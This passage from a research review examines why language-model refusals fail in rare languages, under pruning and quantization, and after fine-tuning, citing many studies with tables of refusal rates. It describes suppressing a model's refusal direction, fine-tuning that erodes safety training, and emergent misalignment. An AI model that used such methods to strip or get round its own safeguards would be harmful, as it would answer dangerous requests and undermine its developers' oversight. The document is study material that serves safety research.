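Machine translation is an alternative explanation, since the training examples were probably less accurate in Hausa or Igbo than in French. The most direct test of the pretraining explanation was also inconclusive. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. Harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow.

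Safety training can reduce failures in languages it does not include. *How I Aligned Your Model* left 16 languages out of its multilingual safety data. On one of its tests, the failure rate of Apertus, an open Swiss model pretrained on more than 1,000 languages, fell from 16.7% to 0 in Armenian and from 22.1% to 0 in Basque, two of the excluded languages. These drops suggest that not every language needs its own set of refusals.

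### Weak recognition or a missing response

A model could comply with a harmful request in a rare language either because it does not recognize the harm or despite recognizing it. The refusal direction, which researchers can suppress to make a model stop refusing, helps distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues calculated it from English requests and found that suppressing it removed most refusals in other languages too. Directions calculated from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. Models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages, which should take much less capacity than a separate mechanism for each.

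The weak point could then be the connection between a language and the shared mechanism. Aziz and colleagues used a direction calculated from high-resource languages to score requests for harmfulness. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models usually refuse. They then adjusted the cutoff for each language, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples, and strengthened or suppressed the direction accordingly. Average selectivity in the low-resource languages rose from 34 to 54.5 points. The models' weights had not changed, so a large part of the original failure cannot have come from a lack of room to store information about harm.

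Models may be poor at recognizing harmful requests in the rarest languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests also overlapped heavily, and directions calculated from those activations had little effect on refusals in any language.

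Languages compete for a model's capacity, so a larger model trained on the same data should recognize more harmful requests in rare languages, and the gap in refusals between rare and common languages should shrink. Results from the Qwen family weakly support this. Wang and colleagues found that the 7B model complied with 74% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 9.6% in English. On the same requests, Ivanova measured 61.5% and 4.9% for the 14B model, which narrows the gap from about 64 points to 57. But neither study reports how often the models refused harmless requests in Yoruba, so the larger model may just refuse more requests, whether or not they are harmful.

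The larger model may also have understood Yoruba better in general. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rated the correctness of answers from two Llama models on a scale of 1 to 5. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised the English score from 4.48 to 4.80 and the average for low-resource languages from 2.67 to 4.01. If refusal improves only as much as general understanding does, small models have a problem with rare languages, not with refusal in particular. Researchers could check this by comparing refusals only on topics where both models answer harmless questions equally well.

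## Compression experiments: which behaviors fail first

Models of different sizes usually also differ in training, so comparing them seldom isolates the effect of capacity. Compression experiments avoid this problem by removing capacity from a single trained model. The most weakly encoded behaviors should fail first, so if training gives refusal too little capacity, refusal should fail before most other abilities.

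### How compression removes capacity

Developers compress models to save memory or make them faster. Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights removed. Wanda, a popular pruning method, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the signal it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights. Depth pruning removes whole blocks, including both the attention and MLP layers.

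Quantization keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. A model usually stores each weight in 16 bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 different values, so the compression program rounds it to one of them. Rounding leaves a small error in nearly every weight. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ try to limit the harm. GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors, and AWQ protects the weights that handle the strongest signals.

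Neither kind of compression quite matches what the theories of capacity describe, because a compressed model cannot reorganize what it has learned. It can therefore lose abilities that a smaller model trained from scratch would have kept.

The idea that compression does the most harm to rare things comes from work on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues found that pruning half the weights lowered accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but harmed performance far more on a small set of rare and atypical images. Rarity was not the only cause, since human reviewers judged that 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others.

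### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci (2026) ran the broadest test in language models, in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise to the weights, setting some weights to zero, silencing neurons and removing layers. The other three were the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT and the quantization method GPTQ. As they increased each kind of damage, they measured performance on 16 tasks, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capitals, copying a nonsense word and answering science questions.

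They corrected each score for guessing and divided it by the undamaged model's score. The share of a task's score that remained was roughly

c = e^(−n × h)

where h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task, and n is the fragility of the task, which stays the same as the damage grows. By the time a task with a fragility of 1 has lost half its score, a task with a fragility of 2 has lost three quarters and one with a fragility of 0.5 has lost 29%. If two kinds of damage give the tasks similar fragilities, the tasks fail in the same order.

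The orders were very similar. Within a model, the task fragilities under any two kinds of random damage had a median correlation of 0.90. The fragilities under the three compression methods had a median correlation of 0.875 with those under random damage. Choosing carefully which weights to remove therefore slowed the decline but hardly changed which tasks failed first.

The order did not hold everywhere. Under GPTQ, each model's tasks failed in its usual order, but the orders for different models barely agreed (a median correlation of 0.095, compared with more than 0.92 for each pruning method). Wang and Bagci also tested four tasks with long answers, including step-by-step reasoning and coding. Only 10 of 16 task-model combinations kept their place in the order under different kinds of damage, so Wang and Bagci limit their claims to short answers.

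The study identifies properties that make a behavior fragile. However, none of its 16 tasks tests refusal or abstention, so it cannot show how early safety behaviors fail relative to others.

### Small margins and rare answers

One of these properties is the answer margin, which Wang and Bagci measured as the undamaged model's log probability for the right answer minus its log probability for the most probable wrong one. Tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier in every model, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. Margin predicted failure better than accuracy did in six of seven models, because a model can be equally accurate on two tasks but have a smaller margin on one of them.

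A simple model of noise explains why. Damage shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, and the right answer stays on top as long as the shift is smaller than the margin. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) expresses this as a formula for the reward models used in reinforcement learning. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, then

chance that the decision changes = Φ(−|m|/σ)

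where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 16% when the margin equals σ, 2.3% when it is twice σ and 0.1% when it is three times σ. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89 to 100% of the changed decisions had margins below 2σ. The formula did worse for general-purpose models used as judges. In one of them, 38% of decisions changed, compared with a prediction of 24%.

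In other models, too, compression mostly changes decisions that were already close. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that one model gave its preferred answer a probability below 70% on 16% of questions, and that these questions accounted for at least 86% of the decisions that changed under 4-bit and 8-bit storage. Compression may be especially likely to change decisions on unfamiliar inputs. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a small decision-making model had a margin below 1 on only 4% of familiar items but on 59% of items from public datasets. Likewise, a model that learned to refuse from a narrow set of examples could still refuse familiar harmful requests after compression but fail to refuse unusual ones.

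Rare facts are harder to learn in pretraining and also easier to lose afterward. Wang and Bagci counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in the Dolma text collection. Among capitals that the undamaged model knew, the more frequent pairs survived more damage, with a median correlation of 0.42. The correlation between an answer's frequency and its survival was 0.38 for science questions but only 0.08 when the model just had to look up a code in the prompt, so frequency seems to matter mainly for recall.

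Answer format and task margin had more influence than rarity, however. The share of ability that survived differed by 42 points between the easiest and hardest answer formats, by 33 points between the quarters of tasks with the smallest and largest margins, and by 17 points between the rarest and most common quarters of answers. Damaged models could often still pick the right answer from a list when they could no longer write it in a required format.

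Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, seem to contradict the result on rare facts. They applied 11 compression methods to three models and found that the models lost a larger fraction of their original accuracy on popular subjects than on obscure ones. Wang and Bagci attribute the conflict to how the facts were grouped. A question about an obscure film can have a very common answer, such as "drama", and in Wang and Bagci's data only the frequency of the answer mattered. Wu and colleagues also included facts that the original model did not know. In their results, models were still more accurate on popular subjects after mild compression, because their original accuracy on those subjects was much higher.

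### Abstention under pruning

Compressed models often do not become less confident when they lose a fact. Wu and colleagues found that the models frequently gave their new, wrong answers with moderate to high confidence, though this varied by model and method. Wang and Bagci found that confidence fell more slowly than accuracy. A rule such as "abstain when no answer stands out" would therefore miss many lost facts, even if the rule survived compression.

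Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, tested abstention more directly. They used 12,148 questions about people from different social groups that did not contain enough information to answer. The model had to choose between a stereotyped answer, another person and "unknown", which was always correct. These are the results for Wanda:

| Model | "Unknown", original | "Unknown", 70% sparsity | Stereotyped, original | Stereotyped, 50% sparsity | Stereotyped, 70% sparsity |
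|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.9% | 33.7% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.5% | 26.5% | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79.8% | 27.0% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |

The collapse at 70% sparsity is weak evidence that abstention is especially fragile, because Gemma had lost much more than its ability to abstain. It chose each kind of answer about a third of the time, as it would by guessing at random. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was more than seven times as high as before.

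Mistral's result at 50% sparsity is more worrying because the model gave stereotyped answers far more often than chance would predict, even though its perplexity rose by only 3.5%. The other two models' perplexity rose more, but they gave stereotyped answers about as often as before. Mistral had already chosen "unknown" least often before compression, so it may simply have had the smallest margins.

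### Refusal under pruning

Pruning weakens refusal. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66 to 97% of the unsafe prompts in the test, and the pruned models refused 29 to 51%.

To compare this loss with the loss of other abilities, Dhoka and colleagues corrected the scores for guessing. Their safety score gives equal weight to refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%. The corrected score is proportional to the model's selectivity, which is the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. For example, a model that keeps half its selectivity after compression also keeps half its corrected score.

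| Share of original score kept | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | SmolLM2 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Math | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Safety | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Instruction following | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

On average, safety was the fifth of the six abilities to fail. Math and function calling, which means asking a program to do something with the right name and inputs, almost disappeared in every model. The order of the other four varied. The knowledge scores for Llama and OLMo are especially unreliable because the original models scored only 7 and 11 points above chance.

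*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows another way to misread a loss of refusal. The study tested the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.6-13B on harmful requests in text and images, and separated coherent refusals from incoherent output.

| Version | Refused | Incoherent | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% |
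| 30% sparsity | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% sparsity | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit storage | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Refusals and compliance both dropped sharply between 30 and 50% sparsity, mostly because the model stopped producing sensible answers of any kind. The smaller drop in refusals up to 30% sparsity is better evidence that refusal weakened, because compliance rose. Storing the weights in 4 bits preserved refusal better than pruning half of them did, and produced far fewer incoherent answers.

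The researchers also pruned only the 30 components that seemed most important for refusal. The model then refused 32.5% of the requests, compared with 32.6% when they pruned random components. In this model, at least, refusal did not depend on a few fragile components.

### Refusal under quantization

Quantization can remove refusals without obvious damage to the rest of the model. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 compressed builds of six models, none much larger than 7 billion parameters. In nine of the builds, refusal fell by at least 10 points while a measure of text quality stayed about the same or improved. The size of the effect depended greatly on the format. The table shows the changes found by an AI judge. The number after Q is roughly the number of bits per weight, and AWQ and GPTQ both use 4 bits.

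| Format | Builds | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 points |

From Q8_0 to Q2_K, compression had almost no effect until precision became very low, which is the pattern a loss of capacity would produce. But the effect of Q4_K_M was about a twentieth as large as that of AWQ and GPTQ, which store about as much information per weight, so a shortage of bits cannot explain the difference. The formats round differently and may also run on different software. Some of the scoring was also uncertain, since keyword matching and the AI judge differed by 65 points on one build's refusal rate.

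The quality measures compared outputs with reference texts in wording and meaning. They might not detect a loss of math or function calling, so stable scores do not prove that refusal failed before every other ability.

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested whether the amount of rounding matters or the particular errors, using three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and checked whether the model continued it. In the other, the model answered jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening. With 4-bit storage, Qwen 2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks, 34.8% instead of 45.0%. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

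The compressed Llama also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it had become more cautious about that style rather than better at recognizing harm.

Kaya then changed the original weights by the same amount as 4-bit rounding, but in other ways. One version reversed the sign of every rounding error, so a weight that rounding had raised was lowered instead. Six others used shuffled or random errors. The table also includes other quantization methods. Each number is the change from the original model in percentage points.

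| Change to the weights | Qwen 2.5 3B, harmful continuations | Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

Shuffled and random errors of the same size changed the rates in both directions, and the changes averaged close to zero, which suggests that refusal did not fail simply because it was fragile. Neither reversed version differed significantly from the original model, but both differed clearly from the version with the real errors. Halving the real errors still made Llama 5.8 points less compliant, although the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

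The result comes from only three small models, with six random versions of each of the two that shifted. Compliance changed by 6 or 7 points in some random versions of Llama, so a single random error can have a sizable effect. For Qwen, the estimate from Kaya's human labels was 19.4 points, much larger than the AI judge's, but it had a wide margin of error.

Margins help explain why random errors average out. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) treats refusal as a cutoff along one direction in the model's activations. Small random errors push some requests over the cutoff and others back under it. If similar numbers of requests are just above and just below the cutoff, many individual answers change but the refusal rate stays the same. Kaya found this pattern with 8-bit storage when the start of the answer was supplied. Between 3 and 10% of outcomes changed, with no significant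 change in the overall rate.

The refusal rate shifts a lot only if the errors push most requests the same way. Kaya checked this with the refusal direction and found that the real errors pushed both models the expected way and the reversed errors pushed them the opposite way. But several versions with unchanged behavior showed a similar push, so the direction does not fully explain the shift. Kadadekar also found that the refusal direction barely changed in any AWQ or GPTQ build, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

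Refusal can weaken even when the weights stay intact. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized only the attention data that a model stores while it processes a conversation. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while its perplexity rose by just 3%. In their account, the outcome depends on whether refusal shares channels (positions in the list of numbers) with a few extreme values that make accurate rounding difficult. That overlap is an accident of where refusal sits in the network, and is little evidence of how much capacity refusal has.

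### Fragility and too little capacity

These experiments do not support a general rule that safety behaviors fail first. Refusal outlasted math and function calling in depth-pruned models. Under quantization, refusal rates sometimes fell while text quality held steady, but they hardly changed in most formats and rose in one of Kaya's models. Developers still have to test refusal in each compressed model, because neither the number of bits nor the quality of ordinary text reliably predicts the result.

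Early failure is also a poor measure of how much capacity a behavior received in training. Developers often include far more math than safety data in post-training, yet math was among the first abilities to disappear. A math problem needs many correct steps in a row. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time solves about 60% of the problems, but only 11% if damage lowers that rate to 80%. In Wang and Bagci's tests, adding another number to a sum made the task more fragile in all 20 comparisons. Refusal may last longer because it depends mostly on one decision near the start of an answer.

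Small margins also have several possible causes. A model may have too little capacity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which would leave many of both near the cutoff. But developers also train models to answer harmless requests that look harmful, which could move the cutoff closer to truly harmful requests in a model of any size. Contradictory training examples could also make margins small.

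Retraining a pruned model without restoring the missing parts is a better test of whether it has enough capacity. Dhoka and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on 1 million tokens of answers generated by the original models, split equally among six kinds of data, including safety. The models regained about 87 to 112% of their original selectivity but only 15 to 38% of their original math scores. The remaining blocks evidently had enough capacity for refusal, at least on this fairly simple test. Math scores were still improving with more training, so the low scores do not show that the pruned models lacked the capacity for math.

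Qwen's results suggest that some of the ability to recognize harm survived pruning. The original model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, a selectivity of 46 points. Pruning reduced this to about 17 points. After fine-tuning with no safety data, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, which brought its selectivity back to 44. It could again distinguish the two nearly as well as the original model, but it refused both much less often.

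Researchers could also test whether rarity makes refusal fragile by compressing models from a pretraining experiment with planted refusals and a harmless control behavior. If the rarer refusals failed first, but no earlier than equally rare harmless behaviors, the cause would be rarity, as it seems to be for capitals. If they failed earlier than those behaviors, something besides rarity would be making refusals fragile.

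## Fine-tuning experiments: whether safety behaviors are overwritten

Unlike compression, fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights without reducing its capacity, so it can show whether a model learned a safety behavior properly and then lost it to later training. Models often refuse less after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data is harmless. It is less clear why, or whether a shortage of capacity contributes.

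### Elasticity

The best-known explanation is elasticity, a tendency of fine-tuned models to return to the behavior they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) derives elasticity by treating a language model as a data compressor. A program can use the model's predictions to compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total loss on that text, so a lower loss means a smaller file. Training on several datasets is then like building one compressor for all of them.

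Ji and colleagues' theorem concerns a model trained on a large pretraining dataset, then on an alignment dataset (examples of the behavior developers want) that is k times smaller, and then on a third dataset that is smaller still. As the third dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, a little later training should therefore disturb the compression of the alignment data about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. The same force stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one.

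The theorem assumes that the datasets are independent and that each follows the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name the Pareto assumption as the main limitation of their theory, but independence is at least as doubtful, since refusals share most of their language and concepts with ordinary text. The theorem also ignores the order of training, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets at once.

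In the proof, the change for the alignment data is proportional to 1/k and the change for the pretraining data is proportional to 1/k², so the factor of k is only the ratio between the two changes. More pretraining text makes the alignment data more fragile relative to the pretraining data, but it also makes both changes smaller.

Even the direction of the effect is in doubt. Ji and colleagues interpret a rise in their "normalized compression rate" as worse compression, but they define the rate as a constant minus the code length, so a rise should mean shorter codes and better compression. Read this way, the proof appears to show that adding a small independent dataset slightly improves compression of the alignment data. This is possible because pretraining text dominates the mixture and the alignment data has almost no influence on it. Adding other data makes the mixture slightly more even,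 which makes anything outside the pretraining set slightly less surprising. The theorem is therefore weak support for forgetting, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. One, called resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained behavior is harder than moving it back. To test it, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained earlier checkpoints on answers written by later ones, and later checkpoints on answers written by earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered general instructions, truthfulness and safety.

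The difference between the backward and forward losses varied a lot. With Llama 2 7B and general instructions, the loss between the first and last checkpoints was 0.167 going backward and 0.235 going forward. With the safety data, it was 0.285 backward and 0.288 forward. Also, a lower loss may mean only that the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, which are easier for any model to learn.

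Rebound means that a model with more alignment training loses its alignment faster when the training is reversed. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, dropped faster after a few negative examples, and ended up lower than models with less positive training. The decline then slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models being close to their pretrained behavior.

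Part of the fast drop follows from the ordinary training loss. A model that gives an unsafe answer a probability of 1% starts with a loss of 6.6 bits when trained on that answer, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives it 50%. The safer model therefore gets larger corrections. This could explain why heavily trained models fall to the level of the others, but it less easily explains why they end up lower.

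Later results with harmless data only partly show this reversal of rank. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned these versions and the original models on 100 or 5,000 ordinary instructions. The versions trained on 256 safety examples started out safer than the originals but ended up less safe in all four comparisons. After 100 instructions, for instance, Llama gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of harmful requests if it had received this extra training and 75.4% if it had not. But the models trained on the larger safety set always ended up safer than those trained on the smaller one (59.6% unsafe answers for Llama after 100 instructions).

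### Reversal without a pull toward pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain rebound differently. An ordinary fine-tuning update raises the probability of the tokens in the new data and lowers the probability of whatever the model currently prefers. They call the second effect the rebound force, and it acts against the model's current behavior whether or not that behavior is safe. They call the effect of the new data's content the driving force.

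In the simplest case, where training on one token does not affect the probabilities of similar tokens, the rebound force at a given point in an answer is

−s × n₊ + (1 − s) × n₋

where s is the probability that the answer will turn out aligned. The narrowness n₊ is the chance that two aligned answers, sampled separately, continue with the same token, and n₋ is the same for answers that are not aligned. A model that begins every refusal with the same word has an n₊ of 1 at that point. If it chose evenly among ten openings, n₊ would be 0.1. With s at 95% and n₋ at 0.05, the force is −0.95 for the single opening and −0.09 for the ten, so the narrow refusal meets about ten times as much pressure.

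Both forces are multiplied by s × (1 − s), where s is the share of aligned answers, so that share changes slowly when nearly all answers are aligned and faster when about half are. The formula has no term for pretraining, so a model can seem to spring back to its pretrained behavior simply because its present behavior is losing probability.

Huang, Chen and Dong tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. As in the earlier experiments, models trained on safe answers quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe ones. Models with emergent misalignment, which misbehave much more broadly after training on a narrow set of bad answers, returned to normal just as quickly when trained on good answers. Ji and colleagues had also found rebound in both directions with film reviews. This follows from both accounts, because the pretrained model lies between the two extremes.

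Huang, Chen and Dong trained Llama and Gemma to refuse, using four datasets that ranged from one fixed template to answers in many styles. The more varied datasets produced safer models to begin with. When the researchers compared models at the same level of safety, those trained on narrower refusals lost it faster, which a theory based only on dataset size would not predict.

The result held whether the later data contained unsafe answers or only ordinary instructions. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca, a widely used instruction dataset that the researchers had also used to prepare every model before the safety training, so this later stage may have partly returned the models to familiar data. The comparison between the four datasets is still fair because all of them had the same history. The researchers could not measure either force directly in models of this size, and they present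 the results only as consistent with their theory.

### Opposing data and harmless data

A drop in refusals after fine-tuning on unsafe answers reveals little about capacity, because no model, however large, can both refuse a request and answer it. Fine-tuning on harmless data is more informative, because a model could learn to solve math problems and still refuse to help a poisoner. Yet refusals also decline after this kind of training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on school math, sentiment classification and code. Each dataset made the models answer more harmful requests, and adding harmful examples to the data made the problem worse.

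Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on very little harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviors. The table shows results from fine-tuning two standard chat models on Alpaca. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. LoRA is a gentler fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

| Later training | Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe answers | Llama, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B, unsafe answers | Qwen, MMLU |
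|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that safety is much more fragile than other abilities, which is true for the shortest training runs. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama kept 69% of its MMLU score above guessing but only 26% of its safe answers. After 5,000 examples, it kept 31% of its safe answers but only 7% of its MMLU score above guessing. Full fine-tuning with these settings evidently damaged Llama's abilities in general, and refusal declined first. Qwen, however, lost a larger share of its safe answers than of its MMLU score in both cases. The LoRA results are better evidence of a problem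 specific to refusal, because after 5,000 examples Llama gave far more unsafe answers but had lost little knowledge.

Harmless data can still be related to safety behavior. Every example in Alpaca shows a model doing what a user asks, so a model trained on it could learn to always comply, which is a small step toward what it would learn from openly harmful data. Math and code datasets have a weaker form of the same bias. Pretraining text with no requests would be closer to unrelated data.

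### The clash over model size

If later training overwrites refusals because a model has too little capacity for all its behaviors, larger models should keep them better. The evidence seems to conflict. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost their safety training faster at first, then more slowly. In planted-task experiments, Huang and colleagues (a different team from Huang, Chen and Dong) found that larger models kept more of a rare task between one appearance and the next, which let them escape the update-and-forget loop.

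The type of later data is probably the main reason for the difference. In the planted-task experiments, the data between appearances of the task was ordinary, unrelated text, so a large model had room for both. Ji and colleagues used negative examples that contradicted the positive ones. Extra room cannot help a model keep both answers to one request. A larger model also usually learns from fewer examples, so it may learn the new answer sooner. The experiment with the Qwen models also gave every size the same amount of positive data instead of bringing them all to the same starting score, and a model that starts with a higher score can lose more of it.

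Research on forgetting in general only partly fits this explanation. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining when fine-tuned on a new domain, while larger models kept more. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less about languages missing from its fine-tuning data than one with half a billion. A capacity explanation would predict both results.

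*RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and found that the trade-off between improving on the new task and forgetting old ones was the same at every size. A survey table in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) includes an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting was worse in larger models.

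Model size has no consistent effect on how much safety a model loses in fine-tuning. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion on several ordinary tasks. The smaller Qwen models lost more safety than the larger ones, but the larger Gemma model lost more than the smaller one.

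Fine-tuning results may depend on how much of a model's capacity pretraining has already used. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models trained on fewer tokens are easier to fine-tune. Similarly, Ji and colleagues found stronger rebound in later checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small model of fixed size, as its training data grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The amount of pretraining data per parameter may therefore matter more than size alone, and studies that compare released models seldom hold that ratio constant.

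Harmless instruction data is an in-between case. A large enough model could answer harmless requests and still refuse harmful ones, so capacity should help in principle. But if the fine-tuning data contains no harmful requests, a model of any size can answer everything without increasing its training loss, so training gives it no incentive to keep the two apart.

To test directly whether capacity protects refusals, researchers could give models of several sizes the same safety training and then fine-tune each one until it had improved by the same amount on the new data. They would do this separately with unsafe answers, ordinary instructions, and plain text without requests. If capacity does protect refusals, larger models should keep more of them than smaller models do, with the largest difference after plain text and no difference after unsafe answers.

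### Formulaic refusals as outliers

How a model words its refusals may matter more than the model's size. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, argue that stock refusals are outliers, meaning that the pretrained model would seldom produce them and that they hardly depend on the request. Half of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". For ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers.

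The first experiment compared how models learn three kinds of response to harmful requests: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence about something else, and natural responses written for each request. The model reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even for requests it had not seen in training. Natural responses could not have scored as high, because the score measured word overlap and each request had a different answer. The result shows that a model can learn a fixed refusal as it would any other constant output, without having to understand what is harmful about each request, but it does not show that the refusal will be easy to lose.

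The researchers then measured how strongly each kind of response would change Llama 3 8B. For four harmful requests, they calculated the loss and the size of the gradient in the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into token probabilities.

| Response | Loss | Gradient size | Similarity to the fixed refusal's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
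| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

The fixed refusal produced a gradient about eight times as large as the natural response did, so the model had to change much more to learn it. This is good evidence that stock refusals are far from what the pretrained model would generate, though it comes from only four requests.

Zhang and colleagues developed NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets) to find out whether natural responses last longer. An instruction-tuned model responds to each harmful request by analyzing why it is harmful. If that model tends to give stock refusals, the researchers first weaken the habit by training it on a few harmful examples and suppressing its refusal direction. They then trained three pretrained models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, and trained them further on 10,000 harmless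 instructions from Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer at each point. The last column gives the share of safe answers that survived the further training.

| Model | Safety responses | After safety training | After continued training | Rise | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed | 49.3% | 74.8% | 25.6 points | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Natural | 28.8% | 58.7% | 29.9 points | 58% |
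| Mistral 7B | Fixed | 23.9% | 86.5% | 62.6 points | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural | 10.5% | 70.1% | 59.6 points | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fixed | 41.9% | 79.8% | 38.0 points | 35% |
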